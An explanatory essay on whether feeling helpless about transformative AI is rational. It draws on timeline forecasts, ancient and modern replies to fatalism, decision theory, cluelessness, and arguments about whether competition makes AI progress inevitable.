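# Helplessness about transformative AI: whether it is rational, and how people cope

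## What a sense of helplessness about transformative AI is

A sense of helplessness is the feeling that nothing one can do will affect an outcome one cares about. Some people who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to change the world radically feel this way about the change itself, and sometimes about their own future too. The feeling includes a belief about how much influence people have. That belief may be right or wrong, but the feeling affects how people live either way.

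In 2023 a content writer with the username bethhw described her sense of helplessness in *An appeal to people who are smarter than me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. She wrote that ChatGPT first made her afraid for her job, and that her employer's promise to keep people in charge of the writing "for now" did little to comfort her. She looked for information and found Geoffrey Hinton, a well-known AI researcher who had just left Google, and then Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic people in the field. Soon she was spending every spare moment on other people's estimates of when advanced AI would come and whether it would kill everyone, which she compared to getting diagnoses from about thirty doctors. Even if the danger was real, she wrote, "I'm paralysed by the thought that I really can't do anything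 about it." Her maths had stopped at GCSE, the exam English pupils sit at sixteen, and she lacked the public standing to warn anyone. She also found it hard to save money or to look for a job she liked.

### Transformative AI and the forecasts of its arrival

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI roughly as future AI that sets off a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition is based on AI's effect on the world, whereas two related terms describe its abilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most mental work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. *Transformative AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, makes the same distinction. A system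 could in principle have these abilities for some time before it transformed anything.

The comparison with the industrial revolution is loose, and Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) offers more concrete markers in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He considers AI transformative once it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, has doubled the global rate of technological progress, or could take over from humanity if its aims diverged from ours.

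Estimates of when this will happen, called timelines, vary widely. The earliest dates of the four below come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised its estimates on 10 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded eight days later in *Quickly, There's No Time* with a slightly slower timeline. Ord's estimate is from earlier in the year. The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events.

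| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would sooner keep its AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | AI that can take over AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
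| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Expert median 2050, quartiles 2039 and 2065; superforecaster median 2047 |

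The survey's years are estimates of when most of the Institute's panel would agree that such a system exists, assuming they agree before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that they would agree before then.

The different milestones explain only some of the spread. Being better than top experts at virtually everything requires at least as much ability as meeting the survey's standard. Yet Lifland and colleagues give it roughly even odds by the end of 2027, while the median expert named 2050 for the survey's standard.

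Timing accounts for some of the rest, because the survey closed six months before a report that led many forecasters to revise their estimates. For that report, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent four researchers to the AI company Anthropic for 11 weeks. They concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of the company's own models. Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as saying that his median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

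Commentators disagree about how much weight to give the METR report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and that OpenAI, on a similar measure, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that the report concerns the automation of AI research and leaves open whether the resulting systems would outperform experts in other fields, where training data may be hard to collect. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can handle in real work are much shorter than forecasts of rapid progress imply.

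Forecasts of slow AI progress also have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what happened over the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. This is a reason to give late dates somewhat less weight, but it is far from enough to establish the early ones. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of expert forecast and concludes that none seems especially reliable. Taken together, this evidence supports about the same range as Ord's, which starts within a few years and extends for decades.

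### Helplessness and the states close to it

A person can expect AI to cause a great upheaval soon without feeling helpless about it. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) breaks that expectation into three claims, none of which is about what people can do in the meantime: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards.

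Anxiety is apprehension about a threat, and an anxious person can still act vigorously. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, responded to the November forecast by writing that he was "scared, sad, and angry". Yet in the same forecast he and his co-authors call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, so he evidently thinks a pause would change something.

Fatalism is the belief that an outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI heavily, includes a fatalistic remark: "It's just going to happen." A fatalist may be untroubled, but helplessness is distressing. It can also be much narrower than fatalism, since a person may feel unable to help while thinking that others can. Eitan Weiss, who was doing mandatory military service in Israel, wrote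 on LessWrong that he was deeply scared and could not contribute to research in any meaningful way for the next two years. He took it for granted that the research was worth doing.

Despair is the loss of hope for a good outcome. It often accompanies helplessness, but the two can occur separately. An airline passenger, for example, has no influence over the landing but does not usually despair of it. *Feelings about the end of the world*, a collection of reactions to AI risk, includes someone who had a couple of months of low mood and depression when AI progressed faster than they expected. Low mood is not yet despair, but this person's came from a darker view of where the world was heading, not from discovering something about their own powers.

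Resignation means no longer trying, and it doesn't have to be unhappy. One commenter in *If you think AGI/superintelligence might be near, how do you deal?*, a 2023 thread on the question-and-answer site Ask MetaFilter, expected something amazing to happen, "for good or bad", felt lucky to be seeing it, and proposed to "ride this coaster".

Acceptance takes more effort. *For Every Ailment*, a text for the non-religious midwinter gathering Secular Solstice, describes it as seeing clearly what is going on and how limited one's own role is, grieving over that for a while, setting the grief aside to do other things, and coming back to it later. Someone who accepts their situation in this sense admits a lack of power without becoming despondent, and may well carry on working.

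### What a person may lack control over

A person can lack control over what happens to the world, over what happens to themselves, or over how they respond, and lacking one kind of control doesn't always mean lacking the others. In the interview study, many participants felt that AI had given them more say in their own lives, but most were very sceptical about what it would do to society. One of them, Elsa, a German actor, writer and personal support worker, described "a feeling of powerlessness" about this. Bethhw's helplessness extended to her own life. She could see no way to influence AI, and her savings and career had started to look pointless.

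People can still have control over their response when they have lost the other two kinds of control. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a 2023 guide for people who work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), describes a high ideal of wellbeing that would survive even if the probability of solving alignment fell to zero. It doesn't claim that most people can achieve this.

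In all three areas, psychologists distinguish people's actual influence from their perceived control, which is the influence they believe they have. People can overestimate or underestimate their influence.

### Three standards for calling the reaction rational

Whether bethhw's reaction was rational depends on the standard one applies, and the people who answered her post applied at least three.

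One standard is whether the belief is accurate. A former teacher who had moved into AI safety work told her that people routinely underestimate how many skills the field can use, and that it needs journalists, content editors and office managers, among others. If that is correct, her belief that she could do nothing was false, however natural it was.

Philosophers call an emotion fitting when it represents its object correctly. Fear of a dangerous animal is fitting, for example, whether or not it helps anyone escape. A feeling of helplessness is fitting when the outcome matters to the person and is beyond their influence. But a feeling can be fitting without being required. Another commenter told bethhw that feelings of helplessness "aren't required responses to any beliefs about existential risk", which is the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. Someone could agree with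 that and still think the feeling is fitting in a person who has it.

The last standard is usefulness, which applies to both beliefs and emotions. A commenter urged bethhw to stop spending all her free time on the subject because such fixation makes people suffer and makes it very hard to think straight. Both reasons would hold even if her fears were entirely correct.

Whether a belief or feeling is accurate and whether it is useful are separate questions. A patient with an incurable illness may correctly believe that no treatment will work, feel fitting sadness, and be worse off for dwelling on it. A false belief in one's own importance might keep a person usefully busy. *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help* calls it "delusional and not helpful" to work against AI danger in the belief that one must be able to fix it single-handedly. The claim that this belief is delusional concerns its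 accuracy, and needs different evidence from the claim that it is unhelpful.

### The argument for helplessness

Behind the feeling there is usually some reasoning, even if few people spell it out. In full it has four premises:

1. The outcome is already settled, or it is so uncertain that nobody can judge whether any action would improve it.
2. Nobody can change the course of AI.
3. Even if people together can change it, one person's part makes no difference.
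4. One cannot plan one's own life either.

Premise 1 combines two different ideas. One is that the outcome is settled, so actions have no effect on it. The other is that the outcome is radically uncertain, so actions may have enormous effects, but nobody can say whether they will do more good or more harm in the long run. Philosophers call this second predicament cluelessness. The thirty diagnoses lead a person towards cluelessness. If they are clueless, they cannot know that anything they do will help, which is a weaker claim than the fatalist's claim that nothing they do will affect the outcome.

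Premise 2 is about people acting together. Accepting it means rejecting what psychologists call collective efficacy, a group's belief that it can act effectively. The premise could be true even if the outcome is still open, because competition or chance might decide it in ways that no government or movement can steer. It could also be false now and become true later. Mowshowitz says that timelines can measure, among other things, the time until a "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change how events play out. He thinks it is unlikely but realistically possible that humanity will pass that point during 2027.

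Premise 3 is that collective action might work but no one person's share in it counts. Bethhw reasoned this way when she measured her school maths against the alignment problem. *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help* is similarly modest about what one person can do but reaches the opposite conclusion. It concedes that there may turn out to have been nothing anyone could do, which leaves premise 2 open. Its writer works on the problem anyway, because averting the danger would take many people who each do a small part.

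Premise 4 is about the person's own prospects rather than the world. It is persuasive largely because forecasts vary so widely. Someone who expects AI to automate all office work by 2028 would make different choices about a degree or a pension than someone who expects this in 2050, and neither can be confident of the date.

Any one of premises 1, 2 and 3, if true, is enough for helplessness about the world, so a person has to reject all three to avoid that conclusion. Someone persuaded that the future is still open may conclude that they are helpless anyway, because they think nobody can steer it. If argued out of that, they may decide that their own contribution is too small to count.

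Helplessness about everything also requires premise 4. Without it, people could be powerless over the course of AI and still have good reason to save, study or change jobs. The reverse is also possible. An official who helps write AI law may have real influence over the technology but no idea what her own work will look like in five years. None of the premises is about how a person responds, so someone who accepts all four keeps whatever control they have over their response.

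## Whether an uncertain future is a reason to stop trying

Premise 1 treats the outcome of transformative AI as either settled or unknowable. The claim that a settled future makes effort pointless is more than two thousand years old, and philosophers have found the mistake in it. The argument from uncertainty is newer and harder to answer.

### The idle argument

Cicero reports the old argument in *On Fate*, which the website Logic Museum publishes in Latin with an English translation. A sick person wonders whether to send for a doctor, and someone reasons as follows:

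1. If it is your fate to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is your fate not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is your fate.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Greek philosophers called this the *argos logos*, or lazy argument, because anyone who followed it would do nothing. Few people who worry about AI believe in fate, but Cicero points out that the argument doesn't depend on it. One can replace "it is your fate to recover" with "it has always been true that you will recover" and keep the rest, so that the argument assumes only that there is a fact about how things will turn out. Applied to AI, the argument is that transformative AI either will or won't end in disaster, so work to prevent the disaster will either fail or be unnecessary.

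This argument would justify giving up on far more than AI policy. Someone who accepts it should also stop looking before crossing the road. Origen, in *Against Celsus*, a third-century work of Christian theology, mocks the argument with a parallel one: if you are destined to have children, you will have them whether or not you have sex, so there is no point in having sex. Bailly, in *Brennan Chapter 16*, a set of lecture notes on Stoicism, adds that being lazy is also doing something. If nothing a person does matters, they have no more reason to rest than to work.

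Absurd consequences show that an argument is flawed, but they don't identify the flaw. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus had a particular need to identify it, because he believed that everything happens by fate. According to Cicero, he replied that some events are fated on their own and others only together with something else. Perhaps Socrates will die on a certain day whatever he does. But Laius cannot be fated to father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with a woman, and Milo cannot be fated to wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. Likewise, a patient's recovery may be fated only together with a visit to the doctor.

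Bailly includes another Stoic example, preserved by the historian Eusebius. Suppose it is true that the boxer Hegesarchus will leave the ring without taking a punch. It would be silly to conclude that he can fight with his guard down, since he will avoid being hit by guarding himself well. Similarly, a prediction that humanity will come through the arrival of transformative AI could be true because of the efforts people make to protect themselves.

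Tad Brennan, the scholar whose chapter Bailly's notes discuss, doesn't think this reply succeeds. He argues that it gives the patient a reason to call a doctor only if the patient knows that the doctor is necessary for recovery, and people rarely know that. Besides, the doctor's visit is as inevitable as the recovery. Brennan compares the Stoic to a passenger in a rocket heading for the sun, who gains nothing from learning that the rocket is also fated to pass the orbit of Venus. Bailly answers that people don't know they are in such a rocket and that they can go by probabilities, since some patients die after going to the doctor but more are cured. He still thinks that the Stoics never refuted the argument and that it troubles anyone who believes earlier causes determine every event. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) also defends one ancient version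 of the argument as a fair objection to the Stoics.

Determinism does raise a real question about freedom. Cicero reports that the philosopher Carneades set Chrysippus's reply aside and argued that prior causes do not fix everything, because if they did, nothing would be in our power, but some things are in our power. A sick person can call the doctor without settling the question of freedom, because even if determinism is true, outcomes still depend on ordinary causes, including people's decisions and the medicines they take.

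Craig (1998), in the encyclopedia entry *Fatalism*, distinguishes the determinist's denial of freedom from the view that human choice and action have no influence on future events. He finds the second view barely coherent and suspects that it only expresses resignation. *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (Blog of the APA, 2019) objects that nobody disputes that choices have influence, so refuting the idle argument does not refute the fatalism that philosophers debate. That may be so in philosophy, but people who feel helpless about AI often do conclude that their choices will have no influence.

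Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, illustrates the mistake with a fatalist argument that he recalls was very popular in London during the bombing in the Second World War. When the siren sounded, the fatalist reasoned that if a bomb was going to kill you, a shelter would not save you, and if no bomb was going to kill you, you did not need a shelter.

Some philosophers reject the first step of this argument by denying that statements about the future are already true or false. Dummett thinks this achieves little, because the fatalist can say instead that "you will be killed" is either going to become true or going to become false, and continue the argument. His own reply grants that if you are going to survive the raid, there is a weak sense in which you will survive even if you take no precautions, just because you will survive. But in the same weak sense, it can also be true that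 if you take no precautions you will die. The two statements sound contradictory, but both can hold if you do go to the shelter, since both are then about something that doesn't happen. For the shelter to be effective, it is enough that you live if you go and die if you don't, and the fact that you will live doesn't rule this out.

*'Idle Argument' Essay* (2005) says the argument fails on either reading of the phrase "whether or not you call a doctor". If the phrase adds nothing to "you will recover", the first two steps are trivially true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If it means that calling a doctor would make no difference, the conclusion follows, but nobody has given a reason to believe the steps.

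### When effort really is wasted either way

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, traces the same mistake to how people set up their options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. He forgets that studying makes him more likely to pass.

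His reasoning relies on dominance. One option dominates another when it turns out better in every possible state of the world. Choosing the dominant option is normally sensible, but the reasoning fails if the choice changes the probabilities of the states. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* therefore requires the states in a decision table to be independent of the acts. "Will pass" and "won't pass" don't meet that requirement, because his choice affects how likely each one is.

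For AI, suppose that a disaster would cost 100 units and that a serious joint effort to prevent it would cost 1. The possible losses are these:

| | Disaster | No disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effort | 101 | 1 |
| No effort | 100 | 0 |

The fatalist's whole case is that making no effort reduces the loss by 1 unit whether or not disaster happens. This leaves out the comparison between effort without disaster, a loss of 1, and disaster without effort, a loss of 100. *'Idle Argument' Essay* illustrates the omission with a general who reasons that a small force is better if he is going to win, because the victory is more glorious, and better if he is going to lose, because fewer soldiers die. He never compares winning with a large force to losing with a small one, though these may be his actual options.

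The remedy is to multiply each loss by its probability and add up the results. If the risk of disaster is *p* without effort and *q* with it, the expected loss is 100*p* without effort and 100*q* + 1 with it. Effort is worthwhile when *p* − *q* is greater than 0.01, that is, when it cuts the risk by more than one percentage point.

| Risk without effort | Risk with effort | Expected loss without effort | Expected loss with effort |
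| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 60% | 70 | 61 |
| 60% | 60% | 60 | 61 |
| 99% | 97% | 99 | 98 |
| 10% | 9.5% | 10 | 10.5 |

In the second row the fatalist is right, because effort requires some sacrifice and changes nothing. The third and fourth rows show that the size of the risk does little to determine whether effort is worthwhile. Effort is worthwhile when disaster is nearly certain but the risk can fall by two points, and isn't when disaster is unlikely and the risk can fall by only half a point. The threshold of one point comes from the ratio between the sacrifice and the harm a disaster would do, so a smaller sacrifice or a worse disaster would lower it. The figures describe a joint effort, and one person would sacrifice far less and reduce the risk by far less.

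A high probability of disaster doesn't make it inevitable. Disaster is inevitable if the risk is 100% whatever people do. A forecaster who puts the risk at 90% leaves a 10% chance of better outcomes, and hasn't said how much of the 90% depends on human choices. Dummett observes that nobody can consistently predict that an event won't happen and believe that they can bring it about. This is a problem for someone who flatly predicts doom while campaigning against it, but not for someone who thinks doom is very likely.

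Many forecasts are conditional. Lifland and colleagues qualify their November estimates with "without a deliberate slowdown", so the estimates don't cover what would happen if there were one. Origen reads the oracle's warning to Laius as conditional too. The oracle said that if Laius had a son, the son would kill him. Origen argues that Laius could have chosen not to have one, since otherwise the oracle would have been commanding the impossible.

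People also don't have to be sure that effort works for it to be worthwhile. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it does nothing and a 20% chance that it cuts the risk by ten percentage points. The expected reduction is two points, twice what the example requires. If the chance that it works is only 5%, the expected reduction falls to half a point, which is too little to justify the effort. Doubts about effectiveness lower the expected benefit by a definite amount, so trying can still be justified if the possible benefit is large enough.

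The effort has to cause the reduction in risk. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, the next toss is more likely to land heads too, although the first toss has no effect on the second. Similarly, careful societies might employ many AI safety researchers and also handle AI well, without the researchers being the reason. In that case, another researcher would be evidence that a society is safer but would not make it safer.

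Brennan compares the idle argument to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which this difference matters. You can take a closed box alone, or take both the box and a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the box if it foresaw that you would take only the box, and has left it empty if it foresaw that you would take both. Causal decision theorists advise taking both, because your choice can't change what is in the box. Their opponents reply that people who take only the box end up richer. On the causal theorists' view, "either way" reasoning is correct here, since the predictor filled the box or left it empty before you chose. But the outcome of AI development is still in the future and will depend partly on what people do. Anyone who treats it as already fixed needs to give some evidence that human action can't affect it.

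### Not knowing whether an action helps

The worked example assumes that effort either lowers the risk or does nothing. Under cluelessness, the other form of premise 1, a person can't assume this because they can't tell whether their effort lowers the risk or raises it.

The philosopher James Lenman gave an influential argument of this kind in 2000. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* explains that many actions affect which people come to exist. A conversation that delays a couple's evening may lead them to conceive a different child, whose life then affects who meets and has children with whom for centuries. The effects anyone can foresee are tiny by comparison. Lenman's target was consequentialism, the theory that the rightness of an action depends only on its consequences. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves thinks the worry extends beyond consequentialism,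 since every plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

One reply treats the unforeseeable effects as cancelling out. If saving a life is as likely to prevent some distant catastrophe as to cause one, the two possibilities add nothing to its expected value, so the decision rests on the foreseeable benefit. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that borrows Lenman's title, defends ordinary judgements of expected value along these lines. This reply relies on the principle of indifference. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) concedes that nobody can give the principle an independent defence, but argues that practical rationality of any sort would collapse without it.

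Greaves accepts the reply for what she calls simple cases, where people have no reason to expect the unknown effects to favour either option. In complex cases, people have specific reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them, and it is much less plausible that these reasons cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. Even if the boundary is hard to draw, decisions about AI often look like her complex cases.

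The American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China might help if transformative AI arrives in 2028 but do harm if it arrives in 2035. They might slow a rival during the critical years. But Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, warns that by 2035 they may well have backfired, since they gave China a motive to build its own chip industry and thirteen years to get good at it. He says the White House considered this while drafting the restrictions but was concentrating on shorter timelines.

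Publicizing an early date for transformative AI can persuade people to prepare, but Ord expects that if the date passes uneventfully, the public may dismiss the people who mentioned it and the wider movement around them. Similarly, research that makes AI systems easier to control could prevent a disaster, but it could also make the systems more profitable and so hasten the next generation.

*Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others, which gives people facing such cases reason to adopt strategies based on those patterns even when they can't predict any particular result. For AI, this suggests favouring measures that would help in many scenarios, such as training officials who understand the technology. But evidence about what tends to work comes from the past, and transformative AI would by definition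 change the world a great deal. It is also hard to list enough scenarios to be confident that a measure does well across them.

People can also learn more before committing themselves. Suppose, in the earlier units, that an action costs 1 and is equally likely to cut the risk by ten points or raise it by ten. Without more information, its expected benefit is zero, so it isn't worth its cost. If research could reveal the effect beforehand, people could act only if the action would cut the risk. Half the time they would gain 10 units at a cost of 1, so the research would be worth up to 4.5 units. Someone who can't yet tell whether a policy would help may therefore still do something useful by researching it.

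This reply also has limits. Waiting for information can use up the time in which a policy might have worked. A study of AI's dangers might teach a reckless developer something useful. The calculation also assumes a fifty-fifty chance, which a thoroughly clueless person would not assign. Asking for more research doesn't make Greaves's complex cases disappear, although research may turn some of them into ordinary risks.

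Cluelessness is still a poor reason to give up, because doing nothing also has unforeseeable effects. Doing nothing saves effort, but this counts in its favor only if we assume that the unknown effects of trying and not trying cancel out. If we assume that, we must also count the foreseeable benefits of the work.

### Drawing comfort or doom from uncertainty

The blogger Scott Alexander coined the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for an inference he found in optimistic writing about AI, that because nobody can predict what will happen, things will be fine. Not knowing what will happen doesn't show that disaster is unlikely.

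Ord illustrates the same mistake with a mayor whose town lies next to a volcano. Experts give a 20% chance of an eruption next year. The mayor notes that they also consider it credible that the volcano won't erupt, and carries on as if it won't. Ord fears that many government ministers will respond to uncertainty about AI by picking whichever credible date suits them.

Pessimists can make the same error. Because nobody can predict the outcome, they become certain that it will be terrible, or that nothing can prevent it. A patient with thirty conflicting diagnoses, to use bethhw's comparison, doesn't have good evidence for the fatal one in particular. Similarly, disagreement among forecasters isn't evidence that AI will probably end in disaster, though there may be other grounds for thinking so.

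Caution is different from this second error. A mayor who sees a 20% risk of a volcanic eruption may evacuate the town because she thinks an eruption would be far worse than an unnecessary evacuation. People can take the possibility of an AI disaster seriously on the same grounds and remain quite unsure whether it will happen.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord accepts that the arrival date of transformative AI is uncertain, but he denies that this makes planning hopeless, even though a project that suits one date may be useless at another. He thinks people should spread their probability over many years, partly because well-informed experts continue to disagree and partly because many of them are very unsure themselves.

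He takes as an example Kokotajlo, who is well known for expecting transformative AI soon. Before the November revision, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. On these figures, someone who planned only for the likeliest term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. The revision moved much of the probability to earlier dates without ruling out the later ones.

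Ord argues against waiting for the experts to agree, because the uncertainty probably won't clear up until events are upon us, when only the crudest responses will be possible. He recommends that governments, universities and civil society give early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be betting too heavily on early dates.

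Slow projects are worth more than people who feel helpless about AI tend to assume. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, including the time to plan, sell, write and publish it and the time readers need to take it up. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the project keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that if a person's best option would take five to ten years to have an impact, it would remain the best about half the time after they accounted for AI timelines.

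The 80% figure depends heavily on Ord's own forecast. For someone who gives transformative AI an 80% chance of arriving within five years, the same book would keep only 20% of its value, so it would have to be more than five times as valuable as a quick alternative to be worth writing. Ord also notes that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which makes immediate work more valuable and can sometimes matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

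Some of Ord's evidence is personal. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close, but he now meets people working on these risks who say the book inspired them. When he first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. These cases show that slow work can pay off while many people expect AI soon. But they are successes that Ord remembers, so they are little evidence of how often such projects fail.

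If transformative AI arrives later, it will arrive in a less familiar world. Ord points out that by 2035 different governments may be in power, different companies may lead the industry, and high unemployment may have changed what the public will accept. He therefore advises people planning for later dates to rely less on the details of current politics and to consider approaches that would fail today.

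This reasoning answers the worry about timing better than it answers cluelessness. A book that might come too late still has a clear purpose. But whether the chip restrictions help at all depends on when transformative AI arrives, so assessing them requires both a broad distribution over dates and some judgement about how much good or harm they would do at each.

### Settled and unknowable at once

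The two forms of premise 1 are hard to hold together. People who give up because the outcome is settled claim to know that the risk will be practically the same whatever anyone does. That is a prediction about the long-run effects of actions, so people who give up because those effects are unknowable can't make it.

People can easily switch between the two in conversation. When asked how they know that nothing will help, they say that nobody can know anything about a future with AI. When asked why they don't try something, then, they say that it is going to happen anyway. These answers undermine each other, because if nobody can know anything about that future, nobody can know that it is going to happen anyway.

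A careful pessimist could avoid the contradiction by arguing that either effort does nothing, or it does something but nobody can tell whether it helps or harms, and that it isn't worthwhile in either case. This isn't the student's mistake about the exam, because whether people try doesn't change which alternative is true. But the argument must cover every action people could take, including research into which actions help. It fails if even one action has a reasonable chance of lowering the risk, little chance of raising it, and requires a small enough sacrifice to be worthwhile.

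## Whether anyone can change the course of AI

Premise 2 is that people can't change the course of AI even if they act together. The main argument for it is that competition between companies and between countries drives AI forward, whatever any of them would prefer.

Arguments about this often fail to distinguish between stopping AI, delaying it and changing how developers build it. Stopping AI requires nearly every capable developer to refrain permanently from building the dangerous systems. A delay can work if only the leading developers take part, at least for as long as their lead lasts. A single company can change how it builds its own systems, for example by letting outsiders test them. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complains that people tend to treat measures with limited effects as if they had none. They count a delay that can't last forever as no delay, and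 a regulation that won't catch every dangerous project as worthless.

### The case for inevitability

Mechanize, a company that wants "the full automation of the economy", argues in its essay *The future of AI is already written* that inventors discover what was already possible, so if one laboratory holds back, another will soon make the same discovery. The essay compares humanity to a stream that takes the easiest route into a valley. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago says the essay's practical message is that you can't beat them, so you might as well join them.

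Discoveries are also hard to keep secret. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists how Chinese developers gain from being a few months behind American ones. They can train their systems on American models' answers, buy the same training data later for much less, read about techniques that have already worked, and sometimes benefit from theft.

States and companies both expect enormous gains from AI. When reporters asked Donald Trump about a slowdown in September 2026, he replied that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

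A simple model shows why competition might lead to an outcome nobody wants. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. The first number in each cell is the value of the result to A, and the second is its value to B.

| | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 instead of 3) or races too (1 instead of 0). B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would have got if both had held back. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither side is reckless.

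Anthropic has behaved at least once as this model predicts. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped the promise in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is strong evidence for premise 2, because Anthropic had emphasized its caution more than most of its rivals and still didn't want to be the only one to stop.

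### When competition decides and when people do

In 2015, Allan Dafoe analysed technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society as it does so. Many scholars use the term only as a criticism. Dafoe argued that determinists and their opponents can both be right, depending mainly on the scale they consider. The detailed history of a machine includes many people lobbying and making choices about it. Over long periods and across many societies, those choices seem to matter less, because societies that reject a powerful technology lose economic or military ground to those that adopt it.

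Household refrigerators are an example of the close-up view. They could have run on natural gas, and MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* attributes the success of electric motors to the power industry's influence decades ago. No country risked defeat by choosing gas refrigerators, so competition left people a choice. It leaves them much less choice when refusing a technology would seriously weaken a company or country, its rivals are able and willing to adopt it, and the advantage arrives too soon for anyone to catch up later.

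AI meets these conditions much better than refrigerators do. But competition only rewards technologies that benefit whoever adopts them. Grace argues that an AI system likely to destroy the world is like the many useless machines that nobody bothers to make. People might build it by mistake, but they have no underlying economic incentive to do so. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), Grace adds that the AI race differs from an ordinary arms race, which one side can in theory win, because the AI itself may win.

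If that is right, racing ahead alone might be so dangerous that it should be worth only 2 in the table instead of 4. A now does best to hold back if B holds back, since 3 is more than 2, but still does best to race if B races. The same is true of B. Each will therefore hold back if it is confident that the other will, so both need a way to check on the other. With the original numbers, checking alone would achieve nothing, because each would want to race even if it knew that the other had stopped.

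Which table applies depends on what the developers believe about the danger. A developer who thinks it can build superintelligence safely still sees a prize of 4. People who are sure that AI is too dangerous to build can't assume that developers see the same choice.

Some critics suspect that the claim of inevitability serves the people who make it. *The inevitability fetish*, by jodi7768, calls it the ideological core of AI. MIT Technology Review points out that prophets of technology earn lecture fees and book contracts, while their audiences get the comfort of believing the future is already decided. Dotson (2015) studied how citizens come to see certain technologies as unavoidable, and treats that belief as an obstacle to democratic control. These are good reasons to examine the claim closely, but it could still be true.

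### Whether a slowdown would hand China the lead

Grace's essay responds partly to Scott Alexander, who had asked whether advocates of slowing AI want to lose an arms race. He argued that their campaigns would mostly slow the United States, so less careful developers elsewhere would build transformative AI first. The strength of this argument depends on how far ahead American companies are and how much of that lead they would lose.

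A ChinaTalk article tries to estimate how far China lags in AI and how much copying reduces that lag. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. The article adds about two months because American companies often delay releasing their best models. Chinese developers would be further behind if they had no American progress to copy. The top American companies have access to about 16 times as much computing power, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Copying from American models seems to eliminate about half of that lead.

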